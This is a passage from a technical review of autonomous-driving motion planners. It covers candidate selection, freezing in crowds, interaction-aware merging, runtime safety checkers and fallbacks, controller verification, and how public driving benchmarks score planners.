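Generative planners avoid this by keeping the two paths separate. Xu and colleagues tune models that sample many paths, each built from a sequence of small movements, and group them into 12 candidates. A related design outputs a fixed set of candidates. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of this kind for production cars in China, which proposes 32 six-second paths, scores them and follows the best. Training moves only the candidate nearest to the target path towards it, which leaves the others free to represent different manoeuvres.

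A planner can also fail when choosing among candidates. Ren and colleagues' planner chooses again every tenth of a second. If such a planner alternated between left and right, the car would still head for the pallet. Phan-Minh and colleagues tested a link to past motion, which is meant to keep successive plans consistent.

A planner also can't choose a path that isn't among its candidates. Phan-Minh and colleagues generate 50 to 150 candidates by rule, discard the unsafe ones and use learning only to score the rest. All their candidates return to the planned route, so the scorer can't select a lane change around a double-parked car.

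### Why a careful planner freezes

Many planners predict what everyone else will do and then look for a path that avoids them, as if nobody would respond to the car. As a result, when a scene is crowded enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that a robot can freeze in a crowd even if it knows everyone's path exactly. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, though they would make room if the robot approached. Uncertain predictions can also block the robot, since a wide range of possible positions for each person soon fills the space, but Trautman argues that they are not the main cause.

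He tested the idea in 488 runs through a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative planner, which did about as well as human operators at densities near one person per square metre. Overcautious planning could also be dangerous, and in one run a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. The experiment is good evidence that cooperation matters in crowds, but stepping aside for a small robot is a much smaller burden on a pedestrian than braking on a motorway is on a driver.

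### The same merge, frozen and pushy

In a hypothetical merge, cars in the nearest lane travel at 15 m/s with 20-metre gaps. The merging car is 5 metres long and its planner requires 10 clear metres both in front and behind, so it needs a 25-metre gap.

When merging from a slip road, a planner that predicts other drivers' motion before planning its own assumes that they will all hold their speed, so it never expects a long enough gap. The car slows down to wait, needs even more room to get back up to speed, and ends up stationary at the end of the slip road. The predictions turn out to be accurate because the car never tries to enter, so nobody has a reason to make room. The planner would therefore get a perfect score on a test of prediction accuracy despite failing to merge.

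Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead have the car predict how a human will respond to each of its possible actions. In simplified notation, it chooses

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\,u_H^*(u_R)\big),\qquad u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R,u_H)$$

where $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the actions of the car and the human, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their rewards. They learn the human's reward from recorded driving. The resulting car merges in front of a human because it anticipates that the human will brake.

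In the example, such a car might enter immediately at 12 m/s, leaving 10 metres in front and only 5 metres behind. The next driver is closing at 3 m/s. If the merging car holds its speed, a driver who responds at once needs to brake at just 0.9 m/s². The plan looks mild only because the model assumes this instant response. After a one-second delay, the driver needs to brake at 2.25 m/s², and after 1.5 seconds at 9 m/s², which is emergency braking. A driver who looks away for 1.7 seconds hits the car.

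A planner can influence another driver without being pushy. The merging car could match the traffic at 15 m/s, indicate, and enter only if the driver behind eases off. A driver who slows by 1 m/s opens the extra 5 metres in 5 seconds. In another of Sadigh and colleagues' examples, the car backs up slightly at a junction to get a human to go first, but in a third it blocks two lanes to push a human into the remaining one. The optimisation's choice of behaviour depends on whether $R_R$ includes the other driver's costs, for example through the courtesy terms described earlier, and on how heavily the planner relies on its model of that driver. A safe plan also needs a fallback in case the driver doesn't respond as expected.

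### MPCFormer

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *MPCFormer*, try to learn these responses from data while keeping the physics explicit. Their model predicts the next state $X_{t+1}$ of the automated car and its neighbours together:

$$X_{t+1}=(I+A_t\Delta t)X_t+\Delta t\big(B^{e}_tU^{e}_t+B^{s}_tU^{s}_t+C_t(X_t-X_{t-1})\big)$$

$U^e$ and $U^s$ are the control inputs of the automated car and the surrounding cars, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Delta t$ is the time step. The matrix $A$ and parts of the $B$ matrices come from vehicle physics. A network learns the rest of the $B$ matrices and all of $C$ to represent how vehicles affect one another. An optimiser then plans the automated car's movements, accounting for the surrounding cars' predicted reactions and enforcing hard limits on distance.

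The training data came from US Highway 101 in the NGSIM recordings. For the closed-loop test, the team simulated the same stretch in Vissim, a traffic simulator in which the simulated drivers react to the tested car. The car had to make three lane changes in a short distance to reach an exit. The table shows averages over six combinations of traffic density and driving style, with 100 runs of each.

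| Planner | Took the exit | Missed it without crashing | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 39.3% | 43.0% | 17.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (a 2020 design) | 71.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| MPCFormer | 94.7% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

The abstract gives the reinforcement learning planner's collision rate as 21.25% instead of 20.0%, but the difference hardly affects the comparison. MPCFormer collided 3 times in 600 runs, a large improvement over these two baselines, though planners that crash in about a fifth of their attempts to leave a motorway are weak baselines. The team reused the 2020 planner's original reward and settings, and tested every planner on a simulation of the road that supplied MPCFormer's training data. They didn't measure how hard other drivers had to brake, so the results don't show whether MPCFormer merged considerately.

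In one check, Hu, Lian and colleagues altered the automated car's future path in a recorded scene so that it sped up and moved one lane to the left. The model then predicted that the car in front would travel 4.1 metres further and that the car behind in the new lane would travel 1.6 metres further. They interpret the first change as anticipation of the manoeuvre, but the second casts doubt on what the network learned, because a driver would more plausibly slow down after someone moved in ahead. Neighbouring cars in recorded traffic often speed up together when a queue clears, and the network may have learned that pattern instead of a response to the merging car. A planner that mistook the pattern for a response would wrongly expect other drivers to cooperate.

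### Training on human preferences and takeovers

Some recent planners learn from judgments about which of several paths is better. Xu and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, had a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) choose the best of 12 candidate paths in each scene. They paired the winner $w$ with each of the 11 losers $l$ and minimised

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

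where $\pi$ is the probability the planner gives a path, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before tuning, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far tuning may change the planner. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser.

On the human-rated scenes in WOD-E2E, the planner's score rose from 7.29 to 8.16 out of 10. Most of the gain came from imitating the top-rated human paths, which raised the score to 7.84 before any preference tuning. Preference tuning without that step raised the score only to 7.44 and increased the average distance from the preferred path from 3.1 to 3.8 metres. The test was open-loop, so other road users did not react to the chosen paths. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that preference labels depend on the instructions raters receive and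 that tuning on rewards may overfit to a metric's thresholds.

Ren and colleagues trained their planner using 11,162 cases in which people took over from it in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers often take over too late, or when the car's plan was fine, so copying them can teach late reactions or discourage good manoeuvres. The team therefore created extra candidate paths by starting each human correction earlier, in half-second steps, and trained a scorer to compare these with the planner's own proposals. They replaced the training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if another path scored clearly higher.

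In closed-loop tests on scenes reconstructed from real driving, the success rate rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, while simply imitating the takeovers raised it to 75.3%. Correcting for late and unnecessary takeovers evidently helps, although nearly a fifth of the tests still failed. The person inside the car also decides when to take over, and may not notice that a driver behind had to brake.

### Symptoms in a driving log

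The same behaviour can have different causes. A car may fail to move off because its planner predicts that every path will be blocked, or because the planner has learned that stationary cars stay stationary. Each check in the table changes or isolates one factor so that engineers can tell such causes apart.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A small position error grows until the car leaves its lane | Drift into states no human recorded | Start simulations with the car 0.3 m out of position and see whether the error shrinks or grows |
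| The car stays put after the light turns green and the way clears | Shortcut from its own speed or previous action | Change only the light, then only the recorded speed and history, and see which changes the plan |
| The car enters the oncoming lane just before a red light | Loophole in the reward | Extend the penalty to the whole junction, retrain and repeat the scene |
| Drivers with priority keep giving way, with no collisions | Manners learned from copies of itself | Replace the copies with drivers who insist on their priority |
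| The car heads between two clear paths, or its steering alternates | Averaged paths, or a choice that keeps switching | Plot every candidate and its score over successive plans |
| The car stops in dense traffic and every path forward has a predicted conflict | Freezing | Supply perfect predictions; if it still stops, let simulated drivers respond to it |
| Drivers brake harder than predicted after the car merges | Too much reliance on influencing others | Repeat the merge with a driver who responds 1.5 seconds late |
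| After retraining on takeovers, the car abandons manoeuvres it used to complete safely | Unnecessary takeovers in the training data | Simulate what the old plan would have done without the takeover |

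## Checking the planner's choices while the car drives

Retraining can remove only the failures that engineers have already found in a planner's logs. A runtime checker can catch some of the others because it tests every path, regardless of how the planner produced it. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) argues that planning software has become too large and complex for formal approval, but that a much smaller supervisor can meet ASIL D, the car industry's strictest grade for safety-critical components. The combined system can then gain approval even if the planner alone could not.

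### Propose, check, fall back

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, describe a system that repeats four steps throughout the drive:

1. A learned planner and a rule-based planner each propose a path.
2. The checker assumes that all other road users will hold their current speed and direction, and rejects any path that would cause an at-fault collision within 2 seconds.
3. A scoring function picks the better of the remaining paths, based on progress, time to collision, comfort and other measures.
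4. If neither path passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

The emergency stop in the last step does not have to pass the check, so the car could brake into an untested situation. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a stricter design that works by induction. The car starts with a verified manoeuvre that brings it to a safe state. It accepts a new path only if that path leaves it with another verified manoeuvre at the next planning step. If it can't find such a path, it carries out the manoeuvre it verified one step earlier.

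In the left-turn example, a car waiting at the line can stay there. It may creep forward as long as it can still stop before the oncoming lane. It may enter only if it can clear the lane before any oncoming car could arrive.

### What the guarantee says

Let $E_t$ be the area the car would occupy at time $t$ if it followed the new path for one step and then its fallback. Let $O_t$ be the area that other road users could occupy under the checker's assumptions. The checker accepts the path only if

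$$E_t\cap O_t=\emptyset\quad\text{for every } t \text{ until the car reaches a safe state.}$$

A car that starts with a verified fallback and applies this test at every step will not hit anyone on its way to a safe state, provided that four assumptions hold:

- Sensing: $O_t$ covers every relevant road user, including people who may be hidden, and measurement errors stay within the margin.
- Other people's behaviour: nobody moves faster, brakes harder or turns more sharply than the checker allows for.
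- The car: its brakes and steering can carry out the fallback, and the checker finishes its calculation in time.
- The fallback: the state in which it ends really is safe.

The guarantee holds however bad the planner is, although a bad planner will trigger the fallback often. It doesn't cover collisions in which another road user hits the car after it has stopped. It also requires the checker to calculate the test correctly, which is harder to establish for an AI-based checker such as Waymo's.

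### Three ways to test a path

| Check | What it tests | What it assumes about others | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-distance rule | Whether the gap is large enough for the current speeds | Worst-case braking or acceleration | Each kind of encounter needs its own rule |
| Reachable sets | Whether the path avoids every place others could be | Limits on speed and acceleration, and usually obedience to the law | The sets grow until they fill the road |
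| Control barrier function | Whether a command reduces the safety margin too quickly | Their current motion, or limits on how it can change | Somebody has to find a valid formula for the margin |

Safe-distance rules are the easiest to run. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that turns five rules into limits on throttle, brake and steering. For a red light at distance $d$, the highest speed that still lets the car stop in time is $\sqrt{2bd}$, where $b$ is its assumed braking deceleration. At 20 metres and 4 m/s² this is 12.6 m/s, and the guard brakes the car if it is going faster. The guard always applies the permitted command closest to the planner's own, and engineers can trace each correction to a rule.

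Reachable sets replace a single forecast with all the movements the checker allows for. Suppose the turning car sets off when the next oncoming car is 120 metres from the junction, travelling at 15 m/s. If the oncoming driver may brake at up to 8 m/s² but won't speed up, the oncoming car will have travelled between 14 and 75 metres after 5 seconds. It will still be short of the junction, so the turn passes the check. If the driver may also accelerate at 4 m/s² throughout, the range extends to 125 metres and the turn fails.

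Assuming that everyone obeys the speed limit shortens the range, but some drivers speed. In *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, Wang, Fernandez and Stiller analysed recordings of German junctions and roundabouts and found that 4.8% of vehicles exceeded the limit by 20%.

The same mathematics can help check whether the automated car still has a safe path. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a large language model to rank possible actions, such as staying in the lane and stopping. For each action, it calculates the states the car could reach without entering anyone's predicted position or breaking a formalised traffic rule. The car takes the highest-ranked action for which this set never becomes empty, or follows a fail-safe plan if every action fails. The exact set is generally infeasible to compute, so *SanDRA* uses a slightly larger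 one. If the larger set is empty, no safe path exists, but if it isn't, a path planner still has to find one. Lin and colleagues stress that the strength of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

On a quiet motorway, a checker can skip some of these calculations, according to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), if the car is inside a control invariant set, meaning a set of states in which it can always choose to remain. A control barrier function describes such a set with one number, $h$, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. Every command must satisfy

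$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

Suppose a car must stay 2 seconds behind the one in front, so that $h=d-2v$, where $d$ is the gap and $v$ the car's speed. With $\alpha=0.5$, a car at 15 m/s that is 34 metres behind another at 13 m/s may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 30 metres it must brake by at least 1 m/s². This braking is gentler than that of a check that does nothing until the limit and then triggers a full stop. However, if the front car stopped instantly when the gap was 30 metres, the formula would require 7.5 m/s² of braking, nearly twice what the slippery road in the earlier friction example allows.

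Finding a valid $h$ for realistic vehicle physics is difficult, so some researchers train a network to represent it. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) tested one such function on a simulated ground robot, and only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. The training had enforced the condition only at sampled states, so it was not guaranteed to hold between them.

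### Verifying a small controller instead of the planner

In principle, engineers could prove that the planner never produces an unsafe path. Verification tools attempt this by taking a range of inputs and calculating limits on the outputs, layer by layer. The limits have to be slightly loose to be sure of covering every possible output, and the looseness accumulates. As a crude example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, a method that treats the two terms of $x-x$ as unrelated will put the result between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. A planner's output also affects its next input, so the looseness grows with every time step.

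Nath and colleagues report that these tools work for networks of a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often have millions of parameters. Even for a planner with three layers of 256 neurons, the calculated limits on the paths grew indefinitely, although the actual paths stayed bounded.

Their solution is to leave the large planner unverified. They sample a path from it, fix that path, and verify a small network that steers the robot along it. The small network sees only how far the robot is from the next few points on the path, so two layers of eight neurons can be enough. The tool then calculates a set $\hat R_k$ that contains every state the robot could be in at step $k$, for a range of starting positions and disturbances. The path enters a library if

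$$\hat R_k\subseteq S\ \text{ for every } k=1,\dots,K,\qquad \hat R_K\subseteq G$$

where $S$ is the set of safe states and $G$ is the goal. When the robot runs, the large planner proposes a new path and the robot follows the most similar one in the library.

On a simulated quadcopter moving in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 paths from a diffusion planner were safe as proposed, and 94.4% were safe when the small controller followed them. For the verified paths, the set calculation guaranteed safety from every starting position in the chosen range. In another test, a million random simulations of one path found only seven collisions, while the set calculation detected the danger immediately.

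Nath and colleagues ran their tests on simulated robots and quadcopters and on one small wheeled robot, not on cars. The obstacles stood still, but a path verified for an empty junction is of little use once another driver enters it. Verification is also slow, taking about two minutes per path for the simpler quadcopter and 36 minutes for a more realistic one. By their formula, if one sampled path in 1,000 is close enough to the path the planner wants, a library needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of containing a match. Verifying that many at two minutes each would take about four days for a single range of starting positions, unless the calculations run in parallel.

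### Evidence from simulated driving

*Mosaic* gives the clearest measurement of what a checker adds. Le Large and colleagues ran 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving, with reactive agents.

| Configuration | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| Either planner alone, with its original safety check | 25 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 |
| Rule-based planner with the shared check | 17 |
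| Learned planner with the shared check | 15 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 16 |

The improvement came from the stricter check and harder braking, not from having two planners. The original checks worked only below 5 m/s and triggered braking at about 4 m/s². The second planner reduced emergency stops, because it often supplied a safe path when the first one failed. The learned planner with the shared check made emergency stops in 0.31% of time steps, compared with 0.12% for the full system.

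The team inspected the 16 remaining collisions and attributed ten to problems with the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin when a crash is already unavoidable. Four resulted from noisy perception or from assuming that other road users hold their speed, and the benchmark wrongly recorded the last two as the car's fault. The four are the most useful to a developer because they show the assumptions about sensing and behaviour failing in practice.

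*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts a learned planner's path, rejects candidate paths that come too close to anyone's predicted position, and limits speed with a separate radar check. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. The researchers then repeated the first 36 routes with parts of the system removed.

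| Version | Collisions | Driving score | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 63.6 | 22 |
| Without the reward for progress | 2 | 53.1 | 15 |
| Without the clearance check | 17 | 58.3 | 20 |

Removing the clearance check barely changed the distance driven, so the extra collisions are good evidence that the check works. The drop to 2 collisions is harder to interpret because the car also drove a third more slowly, and Hu and colleagues caution that a stalled car may never reach the place where a conflict would occur.

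The system is also too slow to run in a real car yet. The planner and the added calculations took about 230 milliseconds per step, but control at the simulator's 20 steps per second allows only 50 milliseconds. The simulator paused until each calculation finished, which is not possible in real traffic.

In simulation, the five-rule guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues increased the success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. However, it relies heavily on the planner network's own detections, map and intended path. Radar gives the guard a partly independent view of solid objects, but the guard cannot detect a pedestrian whom both the network and the radar miss.

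*BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) moves the correction inside the planner by adding a learned measure of distance from obstacles to a diffusion planner. At each refinement step, this measure pushes the path away from obstacles with increasing strength. On 220 routes, one planner's success rate rose from 58.2% to 74.1%, or 35 more routes, and a stronger planner's rose from 75.0% to 76.4%, or three more. The stronger planner's gain in success rate could be chance, because in a separate comparison with repeated runs it averaged 75.2% with a spread of about 1 point. Its driving score rose more clearly.

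Qiu and colleagues prove that the final path is safe, but only for an idealised version of the method with continuous refinement and an exact distance measure. They state that the proof does not directly extend to the system they tested. The correction also changes the path but not the planned speed, so it cannot by itself make the car slow down for someone. It is better understood as an improvement to the planner than as a replacement for a checker.

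### The cost of a veto to other people

Rejecting a planned path can make the car brake suddenly. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s has another 15 metres behind it at the same speed, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the front car's fallback is to brake at 8 m/s², the driver behind hits it. If the fallback is to brake at 4 m/s², the driver behind stays at least about 6 metres back. A count of at-fault collisions may miss the crash, because the driver behind usually gets the blame.

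Gentler braking makes the checker reject more paths, because the car takes longer to stop and the checker has to allow for everything other people might do in that time. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

Stopping can also be the wrong response. If the checker rejects the left turn 3 seconds after the car sets off, the car may stop across the oncoming lane. The oncoming driver, now 75 metres away, then has to brake at about 1.9 m/s² after a one-second reaction, whereas completing the turn would have required no braking. Stopping in a fast motorway lane is even more dangerous. The fallback therefore has to depend on where the car is. The car should stop if it hasn't yet entered the oncoming lane, and should usually clear the lane if it has.

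Strict checks also forbid many manoeuvres that people make without crashing. *High-Level Decision Making for Automated Highway Driving via Behavior Cloning*, by Wang, Fernandez and Stiller of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports that only 76.1% of 12,380 recorded lane changes on German motorways satisfied the safe-distance rule with its recommended values, though none of the drivers crashed. The same team found that 17.1% of 11,081 human crossings at junctions broke their version of the rule. Some of those drivers were probably taking real risks, so the figures don't prove that the rule is wrong, but a car that obeys it will wait in situations where other drivers would proceed.

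Being more cautious about predictions also leaves the planner without an acceptable path more often. When Hu and colleagues required paths to stay clear of every predicted movement with at least a 10% probability, instead of only the most likely one, the share of planning moments with no acceptable path rose from 11.2% to 22.6%.

### Conditions that adapt to context

The Karlsruhe team relaxes the rule for lane changes by also considering the second car ahead. Drivers seldom brake at full force without a reason, which is often the car in front of them. If the second car ahead is far away, the checker therefore assumes that the car directly ahead will brake at no more than half the maximum. With this change, 92.1% of the recorded lane changes pass. But the guarantee no longer covers a pedestrian or another vehicle that suddenly enters the space between those two cars. The team recommends the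 relaxed rule only where a car can easily rule this out, as in merging or very sparse traffic.

The decision-maker is also trained to avoid triggering the fallback. For each possible action, the car simulates hundreds of ways the scene might develop and estimates its progress, comfort, risk and politeness. It weighs these in proportions learned from human drivers, while the safe-distance rules limit what it may do. In 1,000 simulated merges into dense traffic, a simple policy that aimed for the nearest gap needed the fallback 181 times, and the learned policy needed it 22 times. The learned policy also merged faster, in 6.2 seconds on average instead of 8.1.

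On the motorway, politeness depends on the speed and comfort of the vehicle the car affects most. The junction policy uses the average over everyone nearby, which can hide one driver's hard braking when ten others noticed nothing. The weights learned at junctions also favour the driver's own progress and risk over politeness, as human drivers apparently do. In the motorway lane-change tests, the learned policy's politeness scores differed from those of the simpler policies by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence that this approach reduces fallbacks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes the car more considerate.

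At junctions where buildings and parked cars block the view, a policy that approached quickly needed hard fallback braking for 30.3% of 824 vehicles. A policy that always prepared to stop needed it for 2.5%. The learned policy needed it for 7.3% and drove at a speed between the other two. Where the view is too poor for any safe crossing to pass the check, the car edges forward at about 1 m/s to see more. Wang and colleagues consider this "squeeze" safe under their rules, but it may take the car into the path of traffic with priority, so it needs its own safety argument.

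Sharing information between planner and checker can also prevent abrupt stops. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets its safety layer use lane information from the learned system under certain conditions. When a falsely detected obstacle is outside the car's lane, the layer can then often release the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. In a separate test, the safety layer warned the planner early enough for it to change its path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. *AutoAgent0* (2026) searches for a verified recovery manoeuvre before it brakes, though its final braking step does not have the same assurance as the verified manoeuvres.

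Barrier functions can include social conditions too. Lyu and colleagues add conditions that reflect how different classes of vehicle influence one another. They report that these conditions preserve the existing controller's safety guarantees and interfere with the controller as little as possible.

### Logging and judging the veto rate

A developer needs to record more than the number of vetoes. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of cruise control, separately reports the share of time steps in which the filter changes a command, the average size of the change, the share of steps that end in emergency action, and the harshest changes in acceleration. Its first records left out the causes of fallbacks. For each veto, a developer should also record the rule that failed, the road user involved, the rejected path, and how hard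 the driver behind had to brake.

Developers should report vetoes per hour and per type of encounter, such as merges attempted, because a percentage of time steps can make frequent interventions look rare. The emergency-stop rate in *Mosaic* is 0.12% of time steps. That is 197 steps, or about 20 seconds of hard braking in 4.6 hours at the benchmark's ten steps per second. If each stop lasted one second, there would be about four an hour, which passengers and following drivers would notice.

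If a supervisor never switches to the backup planner during testing, the tests can't show whether the switch works. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the switching rules never fired on the benchmark, and the supervisor's whole effect came from routine limits on steering and throttle. To test the switch, developers have to insert faults deliberately and run normal trips for comparison. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) did this with a robot arm. Without a monitor, 83 of the 180 runs with faults left the safe region. The monitor raised no alarms in the fault-free runs.

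Engineers can judge a veto by simulating the rejected path with road users that react to the car. If most rejected paths would have stayed clear of others without making anyone brake, the checker is probably too strict for that kind of encounter. A single harmless outcome is weak evidence of this, because the checker is meant to guard against worse behaviour than people usually show. If the veto rate falls after an update, the planner may have improved or the checker may have started to miss unsafe paths. Engineers can find out which by running the old and new checkers on the same stored paths.

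## Reading benchmark scores

Many of the results in the last two sections come from public benchmarks, which let developers compare planners on a fixed set of driving scenes with an agreed scoring method. A score of 90 can imply different things about a planner's driving, depending on what the benchmark simulates, whether other road users respond to the car, and which events change the score.

### Five public benchmarks

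| Benchmark | What it simulates | Do others react to the car? | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Nothing; it compares a plan with a recorded drive | No | Distance from the human path over 3 seconds, and overlap with other road users |
| nuPlan | Driving on recorded roads, with exact object positions and a detailed map | In one version; another replays recordings | At-fault collisions, lane and road limits, progress, time to collision, speed, comfort |
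| NAVSIM | One four-second plan from one recorded moment | No | At-fault collisions, drivable area, time to collision, progress, comfort |
| Bench2Drive | 220 routes in CARLA, a game-engine simulator | Yes, by a car-following formula | Route completion, infractions, speed, comfort |
| HUGSIM | 436 scenarios with camera images from 3D reconstructions of real streets | Some do, and some steer at the car | Route completion, collisions, drivable area, time to collision, comfort |

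*NAVSIM* presents its design as a middle ground between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The benchmark simulates the car following its plan while everybody else moves as recorded, so it can check for collisions, but the planner never has to deal with the consequences of its own plan. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, give the score as

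$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC falls to zero if the car causes a serious collision, and DAC falls to zero if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC tests the time to collision, EP measures progress, and C tests comfort.

Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as a collision or running a red light. Its success rate is the share of routes the car finishes without a safety-critical infraction, according to *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

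*HUGSIM* (2024) also multiplies by the share of the route completed, $R$, but averages the safety terms over time:

$$\text{HD-Score}=R\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{NC}_t\,\text{DAC}_t\,\frac{5\,\text{TTC}_t+2\,\text{C}_t}{7}$$

A run ends at the first collision. Suppose a car completes 90% of its route, fails the collision test in the last 5% of time steps and then hits a person. If everything else is perfect, it scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or about 86 out of 100. On nuPlan, an at-fault crash with a person would reduce the scenario's score to zero.

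HUGSIM's scenarios are also far from ordinary driving. *PlanWAM* (2026) counts 80 easy scenarios with no added vehicles and 103 extreme ones in which added cars try to intercept the tested car. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, replayed the original human drives, which scored an average of 88 in scenarios without added vehicles and 15 in scenarios with them. This drop shows that most of the score depends on responding to scripted traffic. The 15 doesn't measure human ability, because a recorded drive can't respond to cars added later.

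### What a rude left turn costs on nuPlan

nuPlan multiplies four pass-or-fail terms by a weighted average of four others. With the weights that *CaRL* (2025) reports, the score for one scenario is

$$S=m_{\text{coll}}\,m_{\text{area}}\,m_{\text{dir}}\,m_{\text{prog}}\cdot\frac{5T+5P+4V+2C}{16}$$

*LLM-Assist* (2024) lists the failures for which the multipliers reduce the score to zero: an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, more than one at-fault collision with objects such as cones, leaving the drivable area, driving more than 6 metres into oncoming traffic, or making too little progress. One at-fault collision with an object, or driving 2 to 6 metres into oncoming traffic, halves the score.

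In the average, $P$ is progress relative to the recorded driver, $V$ is compliance with the speed limit and $C$ is comfort. $T$ is 1 if the time to collision stays above a limit and 0 otherwise. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) defines time to collision as how long the car and another road user would take to collide if both kept their current speed and heading.

Suppose the car turns left when an oncoming car is 40 metres away and travelling at 15 m/s. The other driver reacts after 1 second, brakes at 5 m/s² and stops 2.5 metres short of the turning car's path. The minimum time to collision is about 1 second, so whether the car passes the time-to-collision test depends on the benchmark's limit. The table compares this turn with waiting, assuming that the recorded driver turned earlier and that the car does everything else perfectly.

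| What happens | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The car pulls out, the other driver brakes, and the car passes the time-to-collision test | (5 + 5 + 4 + 2) / 16 | 1.00 |
| The same, but the car fails the test | (0 + 5 + 4 + 2) / 16 | 0.69 |
| The car pulls out, and a replayed car drives into it; nuPlan counts the crash as at-fault | 0 × … | 0 |
| The car waits and covers 60% of the recorded driver's distance | (5 + 3 + 4 + 2) / 16 | 0.88 |
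| The car waits and covers 15% of that distance | 0 × … | 0 |

The last score is zero because nuPlan requires the tested car to make more than 20% of the recorded driver's progress, according to *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The formula doesn't include the other driver's braking, because $C$ covers only the tested car's acceleration and turning. The rude turn can therefore score higher than the considerate wait, and a long wait can score as badly as a crash. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by the nuPlan team, calls the scoring scheme an initial proposal that the team tuned by hand.

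None of the five benchmarks scores courtesy. Bench2Drive's speed-based efficiency measure comes closest to penalising obstruction, but it doesn't count the people the car holds up. Testers could calculate forced braking and blocking time from the logs of any closed-loop test with reactive agents, although the results would be only as realistic as the agents' braking.

### Sixteen textbook planners

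UniAD, an end-to-end driving model from 2023, detects vehicles, maps the road, forecasts movements and then plans. Engineers can read the intermediate results, so they can replace the planner without changing anything else. Look (2026) did this with sixteen hand-written planners in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*.

Each planner combines one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to drive along it. The path can follow the lane's reference line or come from one of three searches. A\* searches a grid for the route with the lowest objective value, hybrid A\* uses arcs that a car can drive, and RRT\* grows a tree from random samples. To drive along the path, a lattice planner samples many smooth candidates and picks the collision-free one with the lowest objective value, while optimisation adjusts the controls over the next 3 seconds. An s–t search keeps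 the path fixed and chooses only the speed, and the dynamic window method picks among the arcs the car can reach within half a second.

On HUGSIM, the textbook planners used UniAD's detections, forecasts and estimate of the drivable area, without a detailed map. They passed the same number of waypoints to the same controller. Look tuned the planners on nuScenes and used the same settings on HUGSIM, so they were not tuned to HUGSIM's score.

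The best combination, a hybrid A\* path with optimisation, raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. Nine of the sixteen planners scored above UniAD's learned planner, six of them by more than two standard errors. The other seven scored below it, two of them by more than two standard errors. The table gives the best planner's results by the kind of car HUGSIM added, with one standard error after each difference.

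| Added car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 45.4 | 26.6 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Coming the other way | 30.3 | 12.5 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing the car's path | 37.1 | 22.0 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Driving the same way | 54.9 | 44.0 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| A mixture of these | 30.9 | 21.1 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
| No added car | 67.4 | 59.3 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
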